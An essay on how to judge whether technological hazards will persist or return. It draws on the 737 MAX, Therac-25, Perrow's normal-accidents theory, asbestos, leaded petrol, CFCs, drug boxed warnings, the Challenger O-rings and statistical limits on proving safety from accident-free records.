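An analyst can check the answer by listing the people who could reduce the hazard and what each would lose in an accident. The list has to name the actual decision-makers, which in aviation means the manufacturer's managers as well as the pilots, who share a crash with their passengers. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around a new system on the 737 MAX. The company argued to regulators that the system's good performance on a military tanker was sufficient evidence, although the MAX version differed in important ways. Two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing lost billions of dollars afterwards,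 but that loss was distant and uncertain when its managers made their decisions.

A second check is to compare trends for the people who make the decisions with trends for everyone else. Between 2009 and 2024, the death rate on American roads fell for people in passenger vehicles and rose for pedestrians. That fits the incentives, though pedestrian deaths rose more steeply after dark, which suggests that other causes also contributed.

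### Does failure give quick, visible and attributable feedback?

Engineers can fix a hazard only if they know about it. A boiler explosion is obvious, even if it destroys the evidence of its cause. Other failures take longer to notice or are mistaken for something else.

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. Hospitals in the United States and Canada had eleven of them. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses, and several died. After the first accident, the manufacturer told the hospital that an overdose was impossible. After the second, its engineers could not reproduce the fault. They blamed a small switch, changed that part of the machine and claimed to have made the machine at least 100,000 times safer, but four more patients were overdosed after that.

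In April 1986, a physicist and an operator at a Texas hospital reproduced one fault in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. The fault appeared when an operator corrected the treatment settings quickly, which experienced staff did all the time. An older model had the same software error, but nobody had noticed it because separate hardware stopped the beam. The manufacturer had removed that hardware from the Therac-25. Kroll and colleagues cite the case as an example of overconfidence leading people to systematically discount incidents.

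The harm appeared fairly quickly here, since some patients felt a burn during treatment, but people failed to identify its cause. Delay causes a different problem. If an injury takes 20 years to appear and the design changes every two years, the manufacturer will have sold ten designs before injuries from the first one appear. Leaded petrol is an example of delayed harm.

Inspectors can test a reporting system with failures whose causes they already know. They can place faults in a simulator, or mix old solved cases into the reports that investigators receive, and measure how many the investigators trace correctly and how long it takes. If investigators miss half of the known faults, a low count of reported accidents is weak evidence of safety.

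### Is the system both complex and tightly coupled?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have accidents however carefully people run them, because they are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. It is tightly coupled if a failure in one part spreads quickly to others, with little slack or time to intervene.

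In a complex system, small failures will sometimes combine in a way nobody expected. If the system is also tightly coupled, the damage spreads before operators can work out what is happening. Perrow doubted that an organisation could manage both problems, because staff on the spot must be free to improvise when failures combine unexpectedly, but everyone must immediately follow a set plan when failures spread fast.

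Perrow developed the theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear station in 1979. A valve had stuck open, an indicator led operators to believe it was closed, and they cut back the emergency cooling water the reactor needed.

The usual remedy, adding backup equipment, can make matters worse. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, agree with Perrow on this and give the Challenger space shuttle as an example. Its joints had a second rubber seal in case the first failed, and confidence in this backup helped persuade managers to launch in cold weather. When the first seal failed, it led to the failure of the second.

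Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karl Weick and others replied by studying organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents, including American air traffic control and aircraft carriers. Staff there paid close attention to small failures, distrusted simple explanations, and in an emergency let the person who knew most decide, whatever their rank. Weick and his colleagues argued that other organisations could learn these habits. On this view, people can switch between strict routine and local judgement, so the conflict Perrow saw between the two is manageable.

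Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested both theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using formerly classified records on American nuclear weapons. He chose a case that should have favoured the high-reliability researchers, because the military had money, strict discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accident. He found a series of close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a bear climbing the fence, thinking it was an intruder, and the alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin wrongly signalled that war had begun. Pilots ran to their aircraft, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. Three days later, a radar crew mistook a satellite for a missile from Cuba because someone was running a test tape of an attack at the same time.

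Sagan concluded that luck and individual good sense had done more to prevent disaster than the system's design, which supported Perrow's view. But no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, and Leveson and colleagues point out that the same near misses can be evidence of luck or of effective safeguards.

A record of very few accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems would count against Perrow's theory, provided the systems had been used enough for the theory to predict many. A serious accident in an organisation that already had all the recommended habits would count against the high-reliability researchers' theory, as would evidence that only luck had kept such an organisation safe.

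Both sides can explain away evidence against them. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* (Silvast and Kelman, 2013) concludes that Perrow's theory does not seem to be falsifiable. However long a system runs safely, an accident could still happen tomorrow, and analysts can often draw the system's boundary so that a given accident does or does not count as a normal accident. Bourrier (2011), meanwhile, notes that researchers decided at the outset which organisations were highly reliable. If one of these organisations later has a disaster, they can say it was no longer highly reliable. A fair test would require researchers to classify the systems and state the expected accident rates before looking at the records.

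Perrow's classification has so far matched accident records poorly. He put aircraft among the systems whose complexity and tight coupling he expected to cause accidents, yet aircraft have a very low accident rate. He rated mining and most manufacturing as less prone to such accidents, but Leveson and colleagues note that mines, refineries and chemical plants have often been dangerous. Perrow admitted that he might have judged some systems' coupling partly from how often they failed.

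The high-reliability studies have a similar weakness, because they provide little evidence about whether good habits can make a tightly coupled system safe. Air traffic control is safe partly because its designers made it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and wide gaps between aircraft that give controllers time to correct a mistake. The studies also covered aircraft carriers in peacetime, when crews could delay or divert a landing.

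The most useful objection is that designers can choose how tightly a system is coupled. At Three Mile Island, the pipe layout let steam block the natural circulation of water, and the reactor depended on pumps. Kletz explains that with a better layout, natural circulation can carry away heat equal to 25 per cent of full power. A reactor that has just shut down produces about 6 per cent, so operators have much more time if the pumps stop. The Nautilus Institute's *An engineering perspective on avoiding inadvertent nuclear war* similarly argues that keeping the good safety record of nuclear command systems will require simple designs and as little software as possible.

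Even if Perrow is right that some accidents are unavoidable, they can be very rare. *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (2009), a reply to Perrow, reports that he regards such accidents as inevitable whatever safety practices people follow and however long a system has been running. That view implies a minimum accident rate above zero but gives no estimate of it, and the newest airliners show that it can be low.

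Assessors can check a particular system by examining its design, rather than its industry, to trace how far a single failure could spread and how many minutes operators would have to stop it. They can then run the failure in a simulator, without warning, to see whether the operators find the cause in time.

### Finding the controls with STAMP and STPA

Leveson's approach instead examines the controls that keep the whole system safe. Her accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits, whether or not any part broke. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a method for finding such failures in advance. The analyst defines the losses to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them, maps who controls what, works out how each control could become unsafe, and then looks for what might cause that.

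*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) sets out four conditions for control. The controller needs a goal that includes safety, a way to act on the system, a way to observe its state, and an accurate model of how it behaves. A control can become unsafe when someone takes the wrong action, fails to take a necessary one, acts at the wrong time, or stops too soon or too late.

An analyst using STPA at Bhopal would have started with the condition to avoid, a large stock of MIC that could warm up and react with water. Staff had to keep the liquid between −10 and 0°C, but the refrigeration equipment had been moved to another part of the plant while the tank still held MIC, so cooling had stopped too soon. The scrubber, which should have neutralised escaping gas, was not running, and the flare tower, which should have burned it, was out of service because of a corroded pipe. The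 water curtain was too small for a leak of that size. An operator noticed the pressure rising at about 11 p.m., which met the condition of observing the danger, but the staff had no working equipment to stop it.

The analysis then moves up to the managers who left a full tank without these protections and the officials who were reluctant to enforce standards. A simple rule against holding MIC in bulk while the refrigeration, scrubber or flare was out of service would have covered most of the failures. Someone would have needed the authority to enforce it even when that stopped production.

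The most useful result for judging a hazard is a list of the controls that a low accident rate depends on and who maintains each one. The hazard is more likely to return through a control that needs daily effort from someone with little reason to make it. The list doesn't include an accident rate, so it can't show how low the rate can go. Analysts may also overlook a control or an interaction, and comparing the list with the causes of later incidents can help find what they missed.

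### Scoring six hazards

The next table scores six hazards on the five questions. A score of 2 favours removing the hazard, 1 is mixed and 0 is unfavourable. "Separable" means that people could have the benefit without the danger. The last column of scores is 0 only if the system is both complex and tightly coupled.

| Hazard | Separable | No adversary | Controllers bear harm | Clear feedback | Simple or loose | Total |
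|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler explosions | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Cars hitting pedestrians | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Jet airliner accidents | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Leaks from stored MIC | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Card fraud | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Accidental nuclear detonation | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Several scores are debatable. Boilers get 1 for separability because steam pressure is useful but weak plates and low water are not. Airliners get 0 in the last column based on Perrow's classification, though an engineer might score a particular aircraft higher.

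The totals predict the outcomes poorly. Boilers have the highest total, and their explosions have almost disappeared. But airliners and pedestrians both score 6, although fatal jet accidents became rare while the pedestrian death rate rose again after 2009. Stored MIC and card fraud both score 5, yet the last large American stock of MIC is gone and card fraud continues. Nuclear weapons have the lowest total but have never detonated by accident, so either their total is misleading or luck has prevented an accident.

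Individual answers predict whether a hazard will persist better than total scores do. The two hazards that have clearly persisted, pedestrian deaths and card fraud, are the only ones that scored 0 for separability or for the absence of an adversary. An unfavourable answer to either question may therefore matter more than good answers to the other three. Removing the source can also outweigh bad answers to other questions, as it did with stored MIC. The people in control there bore little of the harm, but lawsuits and regulators eventually changed their decision. The complexity question was the least reliable here, since it wrongly counted against airliners.

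This pattern is weak evidence because the cases and scores were chosen by people who already knew the outcomes. Five questions give ten possible pairs, and with only six hazards it is easy to find a pair that fits by chance. Famous hazards are also an unusual sample, because many dangers that engineers removed early left few records. A better test would take every hazard from a list drawn up in advance, such as all those that factory inspectors recorded in a given year, and ask people who don't know the outcomes to score them.

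## Checking for hazards that appear late or come back

Every test described so far can give a reassuring result for a technology whose worst harm has yet to appear. An early accident record cannot include injuries that take decades to develop, and engineers can only study how a hazard works if they have thought of it. A good record can also go out of date when people relax a precaution or change a design.

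### Latency, accumulation and scale

A late-appearing hazard is missing from the early record. The harm may be latent, taking years to develop after exposure, as with asbestos. It may accumulate, as with leaded petrol, when doses too small to hurt anyone add up in the body or the surroundings. Or it may become serious only when use is very wide, as with the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* covers all three examples.

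| | Asbestos | Leaded petrol | CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 1879 (mining in Canada) | 1923 (public sale) | 1928 (invention) |
| First clear warning | 1898 | 1922 | 1974 |
| Proof | 1930 (asbestosis), 1955 (lung cancer), 1960–64 (mesothelioma) | 1960s and 1970s | 1974–84 (chemistry), after the 1987 treaty (cause of the ozone hole) |
| Control | 1931 (factory dust in Britain), 1998–99 (British and EU bans) | 1970s–1986 (United States), by 2005 (Europe) | 1978 (US aerosols), 1987 (treaty), 2010 (global phase-out) |

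In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs and that its particles looked sharp and jagged under a microscope. Bartrip notes in *Too Little, Too Late* that such references were isolated, and that the conventional view dates recognition of the danger to the mid or late 1920s. The first health study of asbestos workers came in 1930. According to Gee and Greenberg in *Asbestos*, it found the lung disease asbestosis in 66 per cent of those who had worked with the mineral for 20 years or more, and in none who had worked with it for less than four. A survey limited to workers with less than four years' exposure would therefore have missed the disease.

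The cancers caused by asbestos took longer to appear. Lung cancer developed 20 to 25 years after first exposure on average, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, after about 40. Factories became less dusty in the meantime, so manufacturers could answer any new evidence of harm by saying that it reflected earlier conditions. A London doctor made a similar argument to a government inquiry in 1906. At a conference in 1964, researchers suggested that the hazards in one regulated factory might have been eliminated, although few of its workers had worked in the cleaner air long enough for cancer to appear. Gee and Greenberg call this gap in the evidence the "latency lacuna".

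Latency also distorts the accident rate. British asbestos deaths were still rising in the mid-1990s, at about 3,000 a year, although asbestos imports into the European Union had fallen from over 800,000 tonnes in 1980 to 100,000 in 1993. Dividing each year's deaths by the same year's use would make asbestos look very safe when its use was first growing and increasingly dangerous as people gave it up. The rate has to divide deaths by the use that caused them, decades earlier.

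Leaded petrol prompted a health warning before it was first sold. Thomas Midgley of General Motors announced in December 1921 that a lead additive stopped engines from knocking, according to Sutton, in *Thomas Midgley and the toxic legacy of leaded fuel*. Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* reports that in 1922 a chemist warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would hang over busy streets, and the Surgeon General asked about lead building up in the body from tiny daily amounts. Midgley answered that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect, but admitted that nobody had done an experiment.

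The additive then killed about a dozen workers who made it, and the dispute shifted to whether drivers and pedestrians were also in danger. At a conference in May 1925, Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official and paid consultant to the additive's manufacturer, argued that 27 months of public use should have been enough to reveal any poisoning. A government committee studied 252 people for seven months and found no good grounds for a ban. It warned that longer exposure or wider use might change this conclusion and urged long-term research, which the Public Health Service never carried out. For the next 40 years, the companies that profited from the additive paid for all the studies of it.

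A simple formula shows why accumulation is easy to miss. If people release an amount E of a substance each year and it lasts L years on average, the stock after t years is

stock(t) = E × L × (1 − e^(−t/L))

If L, the average time a substance stays in the environment, is 100 years, then after 20 years of constant releases the stock is only 18 per cent of the level it would eventually reach. If releases then stop, 61 per cent of that stock remains 50 years later. Children's blood lead fell quickly after the phase-out of leaded petrol because lead does not stay in blood for long, but soils remain contaminated because lead stays in them for a very long time.

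People regarded CFCs as safe, which they did not think of lead. The Adam Smith Institute's *Tackling the ozone hole* explains that CFCs earned this reputation because they were neither toxic nor flammable, unlike ammonia, an earlier refrigerant. They removed an early-stage hazard from the kitchen by replacing a dangerous material with a safer one, as safety engineers now recommend. But CFCs were so unreactive that they lasted long enough to drift into the stratosphere. In 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that sunlight would break them down there and release chlorine, and that a single chlorine atom could destroy as many as 100,000 molecules of ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation.

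*Stratospheric ozone, global warming, and the principle of unintended consequences* (2013) illustrates the effect of scale. Two years before the CFC warning, Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone concluded that chlorine compounds in the Space Shuttle's exhaust would also deplete ozone, but that a few launches a year would have a negligible effect worldwide. By 1974, CFC production was about 500,000 tonnes a year, roughly 70 per cent of it for aerosols. Testing a single refrigerator or spray can would not have revealed the danger. CFCs also accumulate, with lifetimes of 40 to 150 years by Molina and Rowland's estimate, so the three causes of delay can occur together.

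Governments acted on CFCs with less evidence than they had for the other two. According to the Open University, countries agreed the 1987 Montreal Protocol before anyone had evidence linking the Antarctic ozone hole to CFCs. Some of the replacements, hydrofluorocarbons, do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so this substitution also replaced one hazard with another. British regulators were more careful about substitutes for asbestos. In 1979 they predicted that synthetic fibres that were also long, thin and durable would probably cause cancer too, and later research confirmed this for some of these fibres.

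### Drugs that gained warnings after approval

Prescription drugs, unlike asbestos and CFCs, offer a large number of similar products with known starting dates. *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications* (Lasser, Allen and colleagues, 2002) followed 548 new drugs approved in the United States from 1975 to 1999. It counted withdrawals for safety reasons and new boxed warnings, which regulators reserve for risks such as death or serious injury. By 2000, 45 drugs had gained a boxed warning and 16 had left the market. Five drugs were in both groups, so 56 drugs, or 10.2 per cent, were affected in total.

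That percentage is too low as an estimate of lifetime risk, because a drug approved in 1999 had been on sale for only about a year. Statisticians call such a record censored. The usual remedy is the Kaplan-Meier method, which at each point counts only the products that researchers were still following. If nᵢ drugs are under observation just before time i, and dᵢ of them then run into trouble, the share still free of trouble at time t is the product

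S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … up to time t

Suppose regulators approved 100 drugs twenty years ago and another 100 ten years ago. Ten drugs from each group gain a warning in their first ten years. Of the 90 older drugs still without a warning, nine gain one in the next ten years. The raw share of drugs with a warning is 29 out of 200, or 14.5 per cent. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of the share that gain a warning within twenty years is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 per cent, which matches the actual share in the older group.

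Lasser and colleagues used this method to estimate that a new drug had a 20 per cent chance of gaining a boxed warning or being withdrawn within 25 years, twice the raw figure. The chance of withdrawal alone was 4 per cent. Half of the withdrawals came within two years, but it took seven years for half of all the warnings and withdrawals to appear. The estimate for the later years is based only on the oldest drugs, on the assumption that newer ones will follow the same pattern. *Safety of drugs not known for years, study says* (2002) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said the analysis overstated the problem.

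In 2014, a longer follow-up by several of the same researchers suggested that boxed warnings can take even longer to appear. It covered 748 drugs approved from 1975 to 2009. According to The Hospitalist, 15.2 per cent gained a boxed warning and 4.3 per cent were withdrawn, and half of the boxed warnings appeared after 12 years or more on the market. Part of the increase probably comes from the longer record, since a 25-year study would miss a warning issued in year 30.

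*Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) compared drugs approved before and after a 1992 law meant to speed up approval. The later drugs had 26.7 warnings or withdrawals per 100 drugs, against 21.2 for the earlier ones. Faster approval may have let more harmful drugs through, or regulators may have become more willing to issue warnings. Withdrawals can't show which explanation is right, because they are rare and depend on more than a drug's safety, according to *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*.

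Some of these harms appeared late on the label but had been detected earlier. Trials had linked the bowel drug alosetron to ischaemic colitis, an inflammation caused by poor blood flow, before the FDA approved it in February 2000. The drug was off the market by November.

### How much harm is visible after five years

After the 2002 study, the consumer group Public Citizen lengthened its advice on how long to avoid most new drugs from five years to seven, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills' *New Research Results on Safety of Newly Approved Drugs* (2002). How much a given wait reveals depends on the latency distribution. Let G(s) be the share of eventual harm that has appeared s years after the start. If harm appears at a steady proportional rate and half of it has appeared after seven years, then

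G(5) = 1 − 2^(−5/7) = 0.39

Watching a group of drugs for five years would reveal 39 per cent of the warnings they will eventually need. The table gives the same calculation for a median of 12 years and for mesothelioma, assuming its latencies follow a bell curve with a mean of 40 years and a standard deviation of 10.

| Years since start | Median 7 years | Median 12 years | Mesothelioma |
|---|---|---|---|
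| 5 | 39% | 25% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 63% | 44% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 86% | 69% | 2.3% |
| 40 | 98% | 90% | 50% |

The shape of the distribution of delays matters as much as its average. If the same fraction of the remaining mesothelioma cases appeared each year, with the same mean delay of 40 years, 12 per cent of all cases would appear within five years, and a large enough survey would find them. Under the bell curve, only about one case in 4,300 would appear by then. When the visible share is that small, finding no cases is almost no evidence about the eventual total.

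The table also assumes that everyone's exposure began at once. When people start using a product at different times, many have had it for only a short while. If they start at an even pace over T years, the visible share is the average of G over that time:

V(T) = (1/T) × ∫₀ᵀ G(s) ds

For an illness with a median latency of seven years, V(5) is 21 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for a group that started together. If the number of new users doubles every year, V(5) drops to 11 per cent. On the same curve, only about a tenth of the harm would have appeared in Hayhurst's 27 months, even if sales of leaded petrol had been steady. Nobody knows the latency distribution of a truly new hazard, so the analyst should try several, including the slowest seen with a similar substance.

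### Normalisation of deviance and drift

A hazard that engineers already understand can return while the people in charge believe they still control it. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happens through what she called the normalisation of deviance, in which people break a safety standard, nothing bad follows, and the breach gradually becomes the new standard.

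The space shuttle's booster rockets came in sections, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints. Hot gas was never supposed to reach the rings, but after the second flight, in 1981, engineers found that it had burned into one of them. Tests suggested that a ring could lose more rubber than that and still seal, so managers treated the damage as within a safety margin, although the original design allowed no damage and so had no such margin.

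Before Challenger's last launch in January 1986, NASA had inspected the recovered boosters from 23 flights and found damage in the joints between sections on boosters from seven of them. In July 1985 managers made the O-ring problem a formal constraint on launching, which should have kept the shuttle on the ground until someone resolved it, but they waived the constraint for every later flight. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how the burden of proof reversed. Engineers once had to show that a flight was safe, but by 1986 those urging delay had to show that it was unsafe.

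On the night before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against flying in the cold and were overruled. The discussion was mainly about the earlier flights that had damage, which had taken place at joint temperatures from 53 to 75°F, so temperature seemed to make little difference. But the full record, including undamaged flights, shows that all four flights below 65°F had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature had no effect, all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones only about once in 250 times. The 65°F cutoff was chosen afterwards, which weakens the result somewhat, but the forecast for the morning was around 30°F, far colder than any earlier launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven astronauts died.

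Vaughan's explanation does not require anyone to have knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained why small departures from safe practice tend to go in the same direction. He described an organisation as working within three boundaries, beyond which it goes bankrupt, overloads its staff or has an accident. Managers feel financial pressure every month, and workers feel the strain of their workload every day. Both therefore move away from those two boundaries, which takes everyone closer to an accident. Nobody can see exactly where the accident boundary is, and safety campaigns counter the movement towards it only for a while.

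Backup systems make the drift harder to notice. Suppose a plant has two independent safeguards, each of which fails once in every 100 emergencies. With both in place, one emergency in 10,000 becomes an accident. If the managers stop maintaining one safeguard to save money, the saving appears in the accounts at once. The risk rises to one in 100, but there is still a 60 per cent chance that the next 50 emergencies will pass without an accident.

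Both theories come mainly from studies of disasters, and an investigator who knows that a disaster happened can find signs of drift towards it in almost any organisation's files. Barkett and colleagues concede that their cases show how these processes work but not how often they end in failure. Many departures from the rules are harmless or work better than the rules themselves. A claim that an organisation is drifting is much stronger if someone makes it before an accident and says what evidence would count against it.

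### How a design change restarted early failures

The Boeing 737 had been in service for about 50 years when airlines began flying the 737 MAX, a new version, in May 2017. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. Boeing first intended MCAS for rare, steep angles of flight. During development, the company gave it more control over the aircraft and let it act on data from a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. Certifying the MAX as a variant of the older 737 spared airlines the cost of simulator training.

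Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, which killed 189 people, and on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, which killed 157. Regulators then grounded the aircraft. Estimates of the flights that it had made by then run from about 500,000 to 650,000, so its fatal accident rate was

2 / 0.65 = 3.1 to 2 / 0.5 = 4.0 per million flights

That rate is higher than the 2.45 per million Airbus gives for the first generation of jets, and 22 to 29 times the 0.14 it gives for the third generation, in which it places the MAX. The A320neo, the MAX's direct rival, had been in service since 2016 without a fatal accident. Because there were only two crashes, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 0.4 to 14 per million, but even 0.4 is nearly three times the third-generation rate. At 0.14 per million, the chance of two or more crashes in so few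 flights would be between 1 in 430 and 1 in 260.

The industry's overall crash rate barely showed this. The two crashes added only about 0.03 per million flights, because there were roughly 60 million jet flights in those two years. To see it, an analyst would have had to plot the MAX separately, as with any new model whose failure rate starts high again.

The first crash alone was little evidence that the MAX was unusually dangerous, since an aircraft with an ordinary accident rate can be unlucky once. The FAA learned more by examining the mechanism. After the Lion Air crash, it estimated that an uncorrected fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had made MCAS compare two sensors and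 limited how far it could push the nose down. Redesign could correct the MCAS fault, as with other early-stage hazards, but the fault appeared in an industry that had stopped expecting such hazards.

### Four checks and their false alarms

The oldest check is to follow the same people for a long time, including those who leave. In 1899 a patient told a London doctor that ten people had been working in his asbestos carding room when he joined it, and that he was the only survivor. The doctor repeated this to the government inquiry in 1906, but nobody checked it, though a factory's wage books and the local death register might have been enough. The 1930 study examined only current workers, so it probably missed many who had left because of illness. Decades later, workers at British plants still pointed to the healthy pensioners at the annual party, a group that excluded anyone who had died.

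Follow-up would probably have revealed asbestosis by about 1910 and lung cancer some years later. But it is slow, and it produces false alarms because researchers examine many illnesses, a few of which will seem linked to the product by chance. Precautions taken before the results arrive may prove unnecessary. Lasser and colleagues estimated that four-fifths of new drugs go 25 years without gaining a boxed warning or being withdrawn, so most don't need a seven-year wait. The wait matters little when an older drug works as well, but it matters a great deal when the new drug is the only treatment.

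Measuring doses and stocks gives an answer sooner than waiting for people to fall ill. Technicians could have tested Midgley's claim about lead in the streets with air and dust samples before the additive went on sale. In 1971, James Lovelock found CFCs in every air sample he collected over the Atlantic, three years before anyone worked out their effect on the ozone layer. Nobody had an instrument sensitive enough for this in the early years of CFCs, but comparing production with the amount known to break down would have pointed to a growing stock.

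Investigators still need a baseline to interpret a measured amount. The toxicologist Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory was funded by the lead industry, found lead in farmers from a remote Mexican village and concluded that it was natural and harmless. Scientists outside the industry later showed that people carried hundreds of times more lead than before the industrial revolution. The opposite mistake is to treat every detectable trace as dangerous. Sensitive instruments detect many substances at harmless levels, so a substance's buildup is a better reason to investigate it than to ban it.

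Another check is to reopen the safety case whenever use grows tenfold or a designer changes what a safety-critical part can do. CFC makers would have faced very few reviews, since growth from 500 tonnes a year to 500,000 is only three tenfold increases. They needed to ask where the gas went after it left the can. DuPont, a leading producer, raised that question with other manufacturers in 1972, when they were already making close to a billion pounds of CFCs a year. The committee on leaded petrol had asked for the same kind of review in 1926. On the MAX, making MCAS more powerful would have triggered a new analysis of what happens if its one sensor fails.

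Most reviews of this kind will find nothing. Suppose 2 per cent of design changes hide a serious hazard, and reviewers catch 80 per cent of these but object to 10 per cent of the safe changes. Out of 1,000 changes, they would raise 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones. Manufacturers would then have a strong reason to describe every change as minor. False alarms can also be impossible to identify afterwards. In the early 1970s, scientists warned that large fleets of supersonic airliners would damage the ozone layer, which contributed to the US House of Representatives' vote to stop funding Boeing's design. Airlines never flew such fleets, so nobody could observe whether the warning was right.

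Tracking waived rules is the check best suited to drift. NASA already had the records it needed, since managers had signed a waiver of the same constraint flight after flight. If NASA had required someone outside the launch schedule to approve the second or third waiver, it would have had to make a decision about the O-rings in 1985. The same check would have exposed how little Britain enforced its 1931 asbestos regulations, under which there were only two prosecutions in 37 years. It would have helped less with the MAX, where most of the trouble came from assessments that followed the approved procedure, although a log of each time FAA managers overruled their own engineers might have drawn attention. It would have missed the informal workarounds at Three Mile Island, because nobody wrote them down.

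Counting waivers would produce far too many false alarms. When the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, NASA had more than 3,000 waivers in force for parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle, and over a third of the waivers had gone ten years without review. Most of those parts never caused an accident. Repeated waivers for a part that keeps coming back damaged are a much better signal, and one person could have read all of those issued over the seven flights that returned with damage before Challenger.

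## Judging a hazard when there have been few or no accidents

Trend tests need data from accidents, but people often have to judge a new or very dangerous technology after only one or two accidents, or none. A record with no accidents is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, and a short calculation shows how strong it is.

### The rule of three

Suppose that every trial of a machine has the same small chance p of an accident, and that trials don't affect one another. The chance of n trials in a row without an accident is

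(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value at which so clean a record would happen only 5 per cent of the time. Setting e^(−np) equal to 0.05 gives np = 3.0, so the limit is

p = 3/n

By the rule of three, an analyst who sees no accidents in 1,000 trials can rule out rates above 3 per 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence. That figure is an upper limit, not an estimate of the rate. A machine that fails on average twice in every 1,000 trials still has a 14 per cent chance of completing 1,000 without a failure, so a clean record does not reliably distinguish it from a machine that never fails.

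Suppose a manufacturer wants to show, from its flight record alone, that a new jet is as safe as fourth-generation jets, whose fatal accident rate Airbus puts at 0.04 per million flights. Under the rule of three, the new jet would need 75 million flights without a fatal accident. All fourth-generation jets together made about 21 million flights in 2025, so even the whole fleet would need more than three and a half years to fly that many. A single model making a million flights a year would need 75 years. One fatal accident would raise the upper limit on the accident rate to 4.74/n, where n is the number of flights, and the requirement to about 119 million flights.

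The first years of service therefore provide little information. If an airliner model completes its first 500,000 flights without a fatal accident, that record rules out only rates above 6 fatal accidents per million flights, which is more than twice the first generation's average for the ten years to about 1981. Even this limit holds only if those flights were typical and the design stays the same.

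### Automated cars and critical software

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, applied this reasoning to automated cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Their benchmark was human drivers' record in 2013, when Americans had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The table gives the test miles needed at 95 per cent confidence. The miles in the last row also give a four-in-five chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

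| What the test must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures in the test | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate, to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20 per cent below the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. A larger fleet would finish sooner but would still have to cover the same distance. Small improvements are much harder to detect than large ones. Showing that the cars were only 5 per cent safer than human drivers would take 215 billion miles.

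Tests can settle the question for crashes and injuries far sooner than for deaths. But a low crash rate implies a low death rate only if automated cars crash in roughly the same ways as human drivers do. Automated cars could crash rarely but at high speed. Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as known and fixed, although it changes from year to year, so the test distances they calculated are minimums.

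Their calculation leaves out everything known about a car except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that nobody would build a self-driving car without many precautions, and that these justify some confidence before it is first driven. The writer and colleagues had studied how much accident-free driving adds to that confidence. They found that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after the driving depends heavily on confidence before it.

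Two computer scientists had worked out the reason more than two decades earlier. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing, and an observer who began with no opinion about its failure rate. For this observer, the chance that the program runs for a further t hours without failing is

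t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and about one chance in 1,000 of lasting another million. Airliners were usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the program would first have to run for a billion hours without failing, which would take about 114,000 years on one computer. Under the rule of three, it would need three billion failure-free hours. If flights last two hours on average, all fourth-generation jets together would take about 70 years to fly three billion hours.

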